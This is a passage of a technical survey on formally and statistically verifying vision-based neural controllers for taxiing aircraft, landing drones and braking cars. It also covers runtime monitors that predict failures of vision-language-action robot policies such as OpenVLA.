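Every cell that overlaps this rectangle counts as reachable.

In a constructed example, one cell covers p from 2.06 to 2.23 m and θ from 0.47° to 0.94°, and each step lasts one second. The steering angle lies between −2.4° and −1.4° for all images the generator can produce in that cell. The next position is then between 2.10 and 2.32 m, and the next heading is between −1.93° and −0.46°. These ranges form a rectangle that overlaps two columns and five rows of the grid, so the computation continues from ten cells.

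The rectangle contains every state the aircraft can reach, but may also include states it cannot, which is called over-approximation. To find safe starting states, Katz and colleagues first mark every cell beyond the runway's edges, which are 10 m from the centreline. They then mark every cell from which a marked cell is reachable, and repeat this step until no new cells are marked. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway for every sequence of images the generator can produce. A marked cell might still be safe, because over-approximation may have caused the mark.

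They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. They also computed where the aircraft can be over time, starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°. Within 16 seconds, the set of reachable states shrank to a small region near the centreline and then stopped changing. The proof includes every state that the network's own errors can lead to, so it fully covers policy-induced shift as long as the generator produces every image the camera would capture.

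### What the generated images leave out

Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft steered using Julian and colleagues' network stays on the runway, though with a somewhat different steering law. Julian and colleagues found image sequences that drive the aircraft off the runway. Both results can hold because the proof covers only images from a generator, which need not produce the disturbed images. The generator was also not trained on images from other weather, other times of day or the rest of the runway, so the proof may not cover an intersection or a shadow like those that misled Boeing's network.

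A generator can also miss part of its training data. Katz and colleagues had to simplify their generator so that a verification tool could handle it. One simplified version produced only images from between the centreline dashes, a common GAN failure called mode collapse. A proof using that version would have left out every view of a dash. They avoided this by training a different small network to copy the original generator's images. They also narrowed the range of each latent variable from −1 to 1 to −0.8 to 0.8, because values near the edge often produced images with visible flaws. This removes 36% of the latent space from the proof, although they report that it hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images.

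Katz and colleagues measured that match by finding the generated image closest to each training image and recording the distance between the two. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. This measure correctly favoured the generator without mode collapse, but they computed it on the training images, so it does not show how close the generator comes to new ones.

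More importantly, images that are close together can still lead to different steering. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 moves an image a Euclidean distance of only 0.32, less than a third of the distance produced by changing one pixel from black to white. In tests by Julian and colleagues, 26 well-chosen disturbances of that size were enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway.

### Reducing the over-approximation

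In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identify two reasons why the set computed by Katz and colleagues is larger than necessary. First, within each step, the calculation ignores the connection between the state and the steering angle. In the example above, the upper limit for θ′ combines the cell's largest heading with its weakest correction, although the largest heading normally produces a strong correction. Second, between steps, the calculation rounds the result outwards to whole cells, and the excess accumulates.

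Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by "composition", analysing the generator, the network and the aircraft's motion together so that each steering angle stays tied to the states that produce it. They reduce the second by "unrolling", chaining several steps together before rounding to cells. From one starting cell, the original method gave 55 reachable cells after two steps. Composition lowered this to 40, and unrolling both steps lowered it to 25. When the analysis started from the whole runway, the region in which the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 383 and then to 240.

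They also introduced a harder task, in which a car has to brake before it reaches a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the distance, up to 60 m, and the speed, up to 30 m/s, and the state space is divided into 10,000 cells. The controller acts 20 times per second. Simulations produced collisions from 3,463 of the cells. When the researchers analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any of the other cells safe, even those where the car was far away and almost stationary.

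Rounding explains this result. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves 1.5 cm in one step. But if any part of a cell crosses into the next, the method counts all 60 cm of the next cell as reachable. The computed set therefore reaches the obstacle after 99 steps, or about five seconds, although a car at that speed would need more than three minutes to cover the distance.

Unrolling three steps proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling more steps took too much computation. When Cai and colleagues slowed the controller to 10 actions per second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, although the slower controller led to collisions from slightly more cells. The number of cells proved safe can therefore rise while the controller gets worse.

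### Modelling measured errors instead of images

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and Boeing's network with a table of how often the network makes each error, so they did not need to generate images. Using 11,108 labelled images, they grouped the positions into five ranges and the headings into three, then counted the network's estimates for each true value. The table for headings follows.

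| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined these probabilities with a simplified controller and aircraft in a Markov chain, where the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would go more than 8 m off the centreline or turn more than 35° away from it within a given number of steps.

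The Markov chain uses the error rates for the states the aircraft reaches, so it accounts for much of the policy-induced shift. Some shift can remain within a range, because only three ranges cover 70° of heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume no other distribution shift and that the test images represent those seen in operation.

The chain also draws the error at each step independently of the last. When the aircraft is heading right, the network misjudges its heading 48% of the time. If these errors were independent, four in a row would occur about 5% of the time. But if a shadow that remains in view causes the error, four in a row could occur nearly as often as one.

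The same issue affects the runtime guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. It checks the activity of neurons in the network's later layers for patterns associated with large errors. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the network classified 76% of headings correctly, compared with 70% on all images. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops the aircraft after ten failures in a row. If failures were independent, the probability of this would be about 3 in 100 million. But the ten images would all come from almost the same place, so a real aircraft would probably stop much more often than the model predicts.

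The estimated probabilities are also uncertain because the number of test images is limited. The researchers computed confidence intervals that reflect this uncertainty, but within a two-hour limit they could do so only for runs of up to four steps.

### Working out what the controller needs

The analysis can also start from the controller and determine which perception errors it can tolerate. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave out the camera and network and let the estimates take any value. They model the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of states, then trace back from the failures to find every sequence of estimates that could cause one. The resulting "weakest assumption" allows exactly the sequences that keep the aircraft safe.

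Their smallest model divides position and heading into three ranges each. In this model, an aircraft that is right of centre and heading right must turn left immediately. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates, so any of those three is acceptable. One of them wrongly places the aircraft at the centre, but the error is harmless because the controller still turns left. Testing the network against such rules is more relevant than testing whether its estimates exactly match the true state. Other researchers use data to bound the perception error at each state and then check the controller against that bound, which they call a perception contract.

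A version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates can serve as a runtime monitor. It does not need a second sensor, because each command in the model has an exactly known effect, so the starting state and the commands so far determine the aircraft's true state. The monitor for the smallest model has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach from its starting state without failing. Its guarantee holds for any network in any weather, provided the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts. A real aircraft's position would gradually depart from the calculated one, for instance when its tyres slip, and the monitor could not detect this.

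The monitor also interrupts the aircraft often. With error rates measured on the same 11,108 images, the probability that the estimates violate the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. The method scales fairly well. With 101 position ranges instead of three, the monitor had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

### Deriving images from camera geometry

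For simple scenes, engineers can calculate the camera image instead of learning a model of it. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) do this in *NNLander-VeriF*, a framework for verifying aircraft landing. They express the camera's geometry as a neural network with hand-set weights and join it to the controller's network, so that standard tools can analyse the two together.

The geometry is that of an ideal camera. Suppose a level camera at height h faces along the runway and has a focal length of f pixels. A point on the ground z ahead and y to the side appears fy/z pixels from the centre line of the image and fh/z pixels below the horizon. With f = 1,000, a point on the runway edge 15 m to the right and 1,000 m ahead appears 15 pixels to the right of the centre line. If the aircraft moves 5 m to the right, the point appears only 10 pixels to the right.

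This model needs no training images and applies at every position, so mode collapse cannot occur. But it covers only what the engineers include, which in practice means lines and other simple shapes. Shadows, rain and worn paint would each need its own formula. Katz and colleagues chose a learned generator because an exact formula often does not exist for complicated scenes.

### Proofs for a sample of starting states

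Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, lower the cost of verification by checking a random sample of starting states instead of every cell. For each one, they still consider all the images the generator can produce. If V of N sampled starts are proved safe, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new start is safe is at least

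V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

With their 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 3.0 percentage points, so the formula can guarantee at most 97%. An exact binomial calculation would give 99.85% if all 2,000 starts were proved safe. Both figures apply only to starts drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and only for the number of steps checked.

Ma and colleagues also train the controller to be easier to verify, by penalising starting states from which the computed set of reachable states grows quickly. This gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three other safe-training methods in simulated taxiing, lane following and drone flight, and with a small physical car.

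Their theorem addresses the gap between generated and real images by assuming that every real image lies within a distance ε of some generated image for the same state, and it requires the controller to be safe for all images within that distance. In principle, this could cover small disturbances like those of Julian and colleagues. But if ε were large enough to include the sequences that drive an aircraft off the taxiway, that controller could not be proved safe.

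The assumption concerns the worst case, but Ma and colleagues measured an average. They searched for the generated image closest to each image in a test set and found that the mean squared error fell as they added latent variables. The average error could be low even if the generator cannot reproduce a few of the images at all. The physical car provides some evidence from a real camera, but its generator was adapted with only 400 hand-labelled images from a miniature city.

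### World models with physical conditions as inputs

The latent variables of a GAN have no fixed meaning, so engineers cannot tell which lighting or weather is covered by a proof over a range of their values. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train an image model whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting, so a range of values corresponds to a range of conditions. The verification lets these conditions change at every step, although lighting barely changes between consecutive images. This makes the proof harder than necessary but does not invalidate it.

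They compared their models with earlier generators on simulated images that they had not used to train any of their models. The root-mean-square error measures the typical difference between corresponding pixels in two images. Structural similarity compares local patterns and is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Image model | Parameters | Root-mean-square error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
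| Taxiing | GAN of Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

Akinwande and colleagues used taxiing only to test image quality. For verification, they chose emergency braking, which they describe as the benchmark that remains open. Their procedure first runs simulations to find collisions. For each remaining cell, it then computes forward to find the states reachable from that cell, as earlier methods do, and backward from the collision to find every state that could lead to one. If the two sets do not overlap, the cell is safe. On the greyscale version, the procedure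 decided all 10,000 cells, including the 3,868 that Cai and colleagues had left open. It proved 6,536 safe and found collisions from the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours of GPU time.

This complete result uses the greyscale GAN of Cai and colleagues, which has the lowest structural similarity in the table. The proof therefore covers every image in a set that only loosely resembles the simulator's images. With the more faithful colour world model, the procedure proved 4,677 cells safe, found collisions starting from 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which the researchers had not yet analysed.

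The colour result also required a change to the car's perception network. The original uses attention layers, which verification tools handle poorly, so Akinwande and colleagues substituted a smaller convolutional network. In ten GPU-hours, they could prove 120 cells safe with the substitute and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the substitute's distance estimates were off by 0.38 m on average, compared with 0.17 m for the larger network.

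The measures in the table are averages over simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their models to a real camera. For a proof like that of Katz and colleagues, engineers could test this connection without comparing pixels, because each step of the proof depends on the images only through the range of steering angles computed for the cell. They could record real images at known positions, run the network on them, and check whether each steering angle falls within the range for its cell. The proof step covers any image that passes, even one that looks very different from the generated images, but an image that fails shows that the proof does not apply to the real aircraft. If 3,000 independent images all passed, the failure rate under the same conditions would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Images from a single taxi run are too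 similar to count as independent, so engineers would need recordings from many runs, at different times of day and in different weather.

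## Contracts on vision error for landing drones and aircraft

A perception contract bounds the outputs that the vision module may give at each true state, so a proof that uses one doesn't need a model of the images. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a map M from each state x to a set of outputs M(x) that meets two conditions. "Conformance" means that the module's output at x lies in M(x) in every environment under consideration. "Correctness" means that the vehicle meets its safety requirement even if the controller receives the worst output in M(x) at every step. Enlarging the sets makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

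Păsăreanu and colleagues derived their assumption for TaxiNet from the controller alone, but a contract also has to fit the module's measured outputs. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) presents an early version of such a contract. It takes the centre of each set from data but chooses the shape and size by analysing the control program, so that the system is safe. Li and colleagues fit both the centre and the size to data and then check whether the resulting system is safe.

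### A height estimate as an example

In a constructed example, a drone descends at a speed, in metres per second, of half its estimated height in metres. It must touch down at no more than 0.1 m/s. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than 10% of the true height h plus 0.1 m. The contract is then

M(h) = [0.9h − 0.1, 1.1h + 0.1].

At a true height of 10 m, the module may output anything from 8.9 to 11.1 m. At ground level it outputs at most 0.1 m, so the drone touches down at no more than 0.05 m/s and the contract is correct. If glare could make the module output 0.5 m at ground level, M(0) would have to include that value. The touchdown speed could then reach 0.25 m/s, and the proof would fail.

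During a flight, the drone has access to the estimate but not the true height. An inverse contract therefore maps an output to the set of states that could have produced it. An output of 5 m lies in M(h) for every h from 4.45 to 5.67 m, so the inverse contract returns that range.

### Landing a quadcopter with an inverse contract

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a small neural network as an inverse contract for a real quadcopter. The vision module was a standard routine that locates a printed marker on the landing pad, not a neural network. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised, so the drone combined an image with a position from a slightly different moment.

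The researchers recorded 5,000 samples by fixing the pad at a known position and flying the drone along pre-set paths with varied positions and speeds. The network takes the drone's state and the estimated pad position, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true pad position. Training penalises the network for missing the true position and for making the ellipsoid large.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²), the rate of misses is at most

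training loss + (12L/α)√(p/N) + ε,

where N is the number of samples, p the number of network parameters, L a measure of how sensitive the network is to those parameters, and α a constant in the loss. With N = 5,000 and ε = 0.02, the probability is 96%. But the last two layers alone have nearly 10,000 parameters, so the middle term exceeds 1, and the bound is useless, unless L/α is below about 0.06. The theorem also assumes independent samples, which those from a single flight path are not.

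During manual test flights, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. When the researchers increased the camera's lag without retraining the network, the miss rate rose in steps to 11.05%. The paper gives about 300 measurements per setting, but a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so either the 0.19% or the measurement count must be wrong.

To land, the drone had to switch off its motors within 5 cm of the pad's centre along each horizontal axis and no more than 5 cm above it. If the ellipsoid was small enough to guarantee this, the drone landed. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely at all ten randomly chosen pad positions, while a version that relied only on its first estimate failed at nine.

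The contract clearly helped, though ten successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. The baseline never took a second measurement, so some of the benefit may come simply from looking again at closer range. Sun and colleagues note that a new measurement is not guaranteed to be more accurate, so the drone might keep measuring and never land.

### Refining a contract until the proof succeeds

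Li and colleagues instead look for the conditions under which a vision-based aircraft can land safely. Their algorithm, DaRePC, begins with all the starting states and environments of interest. It samples from these, runs the vision module on each sample, and fits a centre and a radius for M(x), with the radius large enough to include a chosen share of the outputs. It then computes every state the aircraft could reach if its estimates stayed within the contract.

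If all these states meet the requirement, the algorithm stops with a proof. If at some moment they all violate it, the algorithm returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample. If only some violate it, the algorithm splits the starting states into smaller sets, removes environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, and fits a tighter contract to the remaining data. Li and colleagues prove that this process ends if the contract converges to the module's actual outputs as the set of environments shrinks, and if the system meets or violates its requirement by some margin.

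In the simulated landing, a network finds key points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of smaller and smaller boxes along its approach or abandon the landing. The researchers varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

After 12 refinements, the algorithm had removed most conditions with very dim or very bright ambient light. It had also removed a region where the ambient light was close to normal but the sun was about 14° to 23° from the runway direction. Glare there made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. With dimmer ambient light, the same sun angles caused no trouble because the sun supplied the missing light. Testing one factor at a time could easily have missed this combination, since neither factor was a problem by itself.

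The second system was a drone flying through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic simulator, with varying fog and light. It estimated its position with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that better match each new image.

| | Landing aircraft | Drone through gates |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of outputs inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share on the fitting samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
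| Share during new simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Safe runs in rejected conditions | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

The accepted and rejected conditions differ sharply, so the algorithm seems good at finding dangerous conditions. The proof of safety is weaker, because it assumes that every output lies inside the contract. About 410 of 30,000 outputs in the aircraft's test runs fell outside it, an average of 14 per run. One aircraft left the computed set of states, though it still landed safely. The others probably stayed inside because an aircraft responds too slowly for a few bad estimates to move it much, but the theorem does not cover this.

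### Correcting estimates during operation

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract to change what the controller receives. For each output of the vision module, the method finds the contract's preimage, which is the set of states in which the contract allows that output. A "risk heuristic" picks the most dangerous state in this set, and the controller acts as if the vehicle were in that state. For example, if the vision module estimates a gap of 20 m to the car ahead, and the true gap could be between 14 and 23 m, the controller brakes as though the gap were 14 m.

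They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the true state is always in the set and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is plausible for braking but less so for steering. Suppose the set includes positions 1 m left and 0.8 m right of the lane's centre. The left position is riskier, but if the car is actually on the right, steering right would move it closer to the edge.

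The researchers tested the method on cars in the CARLA simulator rather than on aircraft. They ran a controller they describe as safe for three hours in 20 kinds of weather, collected 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, and trained a Bayesian neural network to produce sets of possible states. Its weights are random, so repeated queries with the same input give a spread of answers. They then combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios.

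With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With the vision module alone, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and kept the clear-sky scenarios safe. In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the correction did not work just by making the car crawl or stop. Miao and colleagues found that in the 12 remaining scenarios the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

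### Whether a new controller needs a new contract

Li and colleagues concede that their approach "may seem circular", because the contract has to cover every state the vehicle can reach, and those states depend on the errors the contract describes. They avoid this circularity by fitting the contract over a region much larger than the vehicle should need. The vehicle starts inside this region, where its outputs conform to the contract, so its next state lies in the computed set of reachable states. If that set is also inside the region, the outputs conform there too, and the same reasoning applies at each later step until the run ends.

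If every output in the region conformed, a new controller would not need a new contract. Engineers would only have to recompute the reachable states and check that they stayed inside the region. Policy-induced shift would change how often the vehicle visited each state, but this would not matter because the contract would hold at all of them. Dixit and colleagues reasoned the same way when they scored each room by its worst position.

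But contracts fitted to data hold for only a share of the outputs, and that share depends on where the vehicle goes. Suppose the 7.6% of outputs outside the aircraft's contract all came from the last tenth of the sampled states. The contract would then fail 76% of the time in those states, and a controller that kept the aircraft there longer would encounter more failures. The drone's contract depends even more on the route, because the particle filter also uses earlier images. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path, and a path with sharper turns would need new samples.

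A learned inverse contract can also be too narrow for a new controller. In the height example, an output of 5 m can come from any height between 4.45 and 5.67 m. If the training flights produced that output only at heights between 4.8 and 5.2 m, the network would learn roughly that range, and a drone that hovered at 5.5 m could receive a set that leaves out its true height. Sun and colleagues reduced this risk by varying the training paths, and their manual test flights give some evidence that the contract works for other ways of flying. Much faster flight could still be a problem, because a lag of 0.05 seconds causes an error of 5 cm at 1 m/s and 15 cm at 3 m/s, and the network can allow for this only at speeds like those in its training data.

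Miao and colleagues used the same contract with three controllers, which allows a rough comparison. The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. The paper does not identify the controller that gathered the training data. The third controller may have steered the car into states where the contract was less reliable, or it may have been less tolerant of the same misses. Measuring the miss rate separately for each controller would help distinguish these explanations.

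Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calibrate with the controller they verify, so a new controller requires new data, but their guarantee covers whole runs. They divide the state space into regions and record the largest vision error in each region during each calibration run. Conformal prediction then gives an error bound for each region, and in at least 95% of new runs the error stays within these bounds throughout the run.

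They tested this on a simulated car that estimates its position from camera images and has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. The images were blurred, unlike those used to train the vision network. With seven regions, the errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs. The computed set of reachable states was 21% smaller than with the best time-varying bounds, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. The calibration images were blurred too, so the experiment did not test the bounds under a new shift.

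Even a careful calibration can mislead when the controller uses the error bound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example in which a learned motion model is wrong about which way an action moves the system. The controller used for calibration always happens to push the system away from danger, so every calibration run is safe. A new controller that adds the resulting margin pushes hard in the direction the model predicts is safe and drives the system across the safety boundary.

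Computing a contract without samples would remove the dependence on the calibration controller. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) does this by using reachability analysis to find a set of positions and orientations that could have produced a given image. In a simulated landing with 100 random poses, the set contained the true pose every time, though it was less precise far from the runway, where different poses produce similar images. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) works in the opposite direction, computing bounds on the images that a camera could capture over a continuous range of poses. It uses Gaussian splats, which are three-dimensional scene models that engineers can build from photographs. A new controller can use the same bounds as long as it keeps the camera within that range. However, the bounds apply only to the modelled scenes, so a runway that has since been repainted or covered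 in snow would need a new model.

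## Monitors that warn before a vision-language-action robot fails

A perception contract needs a vision output with a physical meaning, such as a height, so that engineers can measure its error. Vision-language-action policies usually have no such output, and their intermediate features are thousands of numbers without individual meanings. Many researchers therefore try to predict failure itself, using runtime monitors that score each moment of a run and warn when the score crosses a threshold.

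### A probe inside OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether OpenVLA's internal features signal an upcoming failure. They ran the frozen policy on five tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, with 20 runs per task. They then repeated the runs from the same starting states with altered camera images. Covering part of each image with a black rectangle lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%.

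At every step, they recorded the activations in one layer of the network and fitted a linear probe to them. The probe's score is

r = σ(w·z + b),

where z is the vector of activations after rescaling and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting chooses w and b so that r is high in the last steps before a failure and low elsewhere. The time of failure is the first moment at which a simple rule detects a wrong object in the gripper, a dropped object or a lack of progress over 25 steps. If none of these occurs in a failed run, it is the end of the run.

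A step counted as "pre-failure" if the failure came within 15 steps. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-failure step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other step, so guessing gives 0.5. In the failed runs with covered images, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 on the best of three layers. A second monitor, which measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied when the image moved slightly, reached only 0.496.

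The 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would work on new runs. The fitting and evaluation runs used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so some may have been nearly identical. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as separation in hindsight rather than prediction.

Another of their experiments suggests that the result is fragile. The same probe's AUROC fell to 0.815 when a warning made the robot pause, by replacing its action with a dummy one, and to 0.740 when a warning made it repeat its previous action. The tasks and the black rectangle were unchanged, so the most likely reason is that the interruptions sent the robot along paths absent from the fitting data. Policy-induced shift can therefore affect a monitor as well as the policy it monitors.

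The probe may also have learned how far a run has progressed. Failures tend to come late, especially those the researchers date to the end of the run, so a score that only counted steps would rank many pre-failure steps correctly. Comparing the probe with a step counter would show how much the probe adds.

### From ranking steps to raising warnings

The same probe scored 0.352 on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), far below its AUROC. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of pre-failure steps that the monitor catches. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. The probe still did much better than guessing, whose AUPRC equals the share of pre-failure steps. That share is about 0.03 if a failed run lasts around 500 steps.

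AUROC and average precision diverge because pre-failure steps are rare. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, 10 are pre-failure steps, and a monitor catches 90% of them while giving false alarms on 5% of the rest. It raises 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of its warnings are right. The AUROC of this yes-or-no monitor is 0.925, but its average precision is about 0.14. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were pre-failure steps, its AUROC would be the same, but 67% of its warnings would be right.

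Mahato and Ren measured how often the probe would interrupt a robot by running the policy on unaltered images, with the threshold set at the 95th percentile of the scores. A warning required two consecutive steps above the threshold, lasted three steps, and blocked further warnings for five steps. Even so, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. They used the same runs to set the threshold and count the warnings, so new runs could produce more. But 43 of the 100 unaltered runs in the main experiment failed, so some warnings may have been justified.

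A long lead time can also result from false alarms. In the runs where warnings paused the robot and a rectangle covered part of the image, the probe's reported lead time was 182 steps. The probe had learned to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, so most of that lead probably comes from early false alarms. A simpler monitor, which scored each step along the average difference between failed and successful runs, had a lead time of 375 steps in the same test, although its AUROC was only 0.612.

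### Monitors that need only successful runs

Failures are hard to collect on real robots, so several monitors learn only from successful runs. The simplest use novelty scores, which measure how far the current features lie from those in successful runs. One version measures the distance to the nearest stored examples. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) also trains without failures, turning signs of uncertainty into a single score and applying a threshold that varies over the run. Later papers use one of its scores, LogpZO, as a standard baseline.

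A second design samples several actions for the same image and measures how much they disagree. It requires a policy that chooses its actions partly at random, and the repeated sampling takes time. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured 67 milliseconds for one decision by the policy π0.5 and about 224 milliseconds for a monitor that drew 32 samples. Measuring disagreement also cannot detect a policy that is consistently wrong.

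*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which compares a policy's successive plans. Many policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out 8, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. Sentinel's first component, STAC, samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets of actions for that period. A large distance means that the plan has changed, for example in which side of an obstacle to pass. The threshold for a large distance comes from successful runs.

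STAC cannot detect when a robot keeps making the same mistake. In the one-number loop, for example, the action stays the same while the robot drifts away, so successive plans would agree perfectly. Sentinel's second component is meant to catch such cases. It uses a vision-language model to judge, from a video of the run and a description of the task, whether the robot is making progress. This check is slower, but a stalled robot seldom needs an immediate response.

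Agia reports that in simulated and real tasks, the two components together detected over 97% of failures by diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. STAC does not apply directly to OpenVLA, which outputs only one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

### Monitors that learn from failures

SAFE, by Gu and colleagues (2025), trains a small network on a policy's internal features to separate failed runs from successful ones. People usually label only the outcome of a run, because marking the exact moment of failure takes much longer. But a robot that drops a plate at the end of a run may have done everything right until then, so labeling every step a failure trains the monitor to classify many normal actions as dangerous.

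*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two training losses. One requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful run by a margin. The other finds the step where a failed run's score rises most and requires the average score from that step on to exceed the average before it. For instance, if the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the largest rise is at the fourth step, and the average is 0.13 before that step and 0.85 from it on. Training therefore estimates when each failure began without labels for individual steps.

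On OpenVLA, this raised balanced accuracy from 0.823 with SAFE to 0.852 on tasks the monitor was trained on, and from 0.775 to 0.834 on new tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs in which the monitor warns and the share of successful runs in which it does not. The monitor takes about a millisecond per step because the policy has already computed the features.

ReAP estimates both the current risk of failure and the risk after the robot carries out its planned actions. Liu and colleagues first train a detector on top of a frozen DINOv2 encoder to estimate the current risk from camera images. The training target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. They then freeze the detector and train a second network to predict, from the current features and the planned actions, the features the detector would compute afterwards.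 The detector's last layer converts these predicted features into a future risk. ReAP raises a warning if either risk crosses its threshold.

The second network's accuracy depends on the planned actions. When the researchers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665.

Predicting features also avoids a problem in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* by Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), who forecast whether a simulated racing car would stay on its track. Some of their monitors predicted future images and then classified them as safe or unsafe. The predicted images were distorted, so the monitor itself created a distribution shift for a classifier trained on real images. They therefore trained one classifier on deliberately altered images and wrote another by hand, using the car's fixed position in the image. ReAP's predicted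 features can also be wrong, but its training directly penalises errors in the resulting risk estimate.

### Detection rates, false alarms and timing

Liu and colleagues compared several monitors on the same LIBERO-10 runs, 150 by OpenVLA and 150 by the policy π0. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their detection counts and balanced accuracies. The timing is the average gap between the first warning and the start of the failure, as a percentage of the run, counting only failures the monitor detected. Diff-DAgger uses a diffusion model's training error as a sign of uncertainty.

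| Policy and monitor | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LogpZO | 30% | 24% | 7.4% late |
| OpenVLA, SAFE | 49% | 12% | 5.0% late |
| OpenVLA, ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8.1% early |
| π0, Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12.0% early |
| π0, STAC | 94% | 78% | 7.6% early |
| π0, LogpZO | 84% | 12% | 9.7% late |
| π0, SAFE | 84% | 11% | 1.9% late |
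| π0, ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% early |

Diff-DAgger and STAC detected the most failures and warned early, but they also raised false alarms in most successful runs. A detection rate such as Sentinel's 97% is therefore hard to judge without the false-alarm rate. ReAP offers the best compromise between detection and false alarms in this comparison. With OpenVLA, it warned about 43 steps before the failure began, or 8.1% of a 535-step failed run. The timings are approximate because another AI model estimated when each failure began.

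Liu and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, and small choices can change such results a lot. They trained SAFE on the same rising target as ReAP, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.687 with OpenVLA. With a constant failure label, SAFE reached 0.797, close to the value Park and colleagues report, but its average warning came later, at 93% of the run instead of 64%, counting missed failures as 100%.

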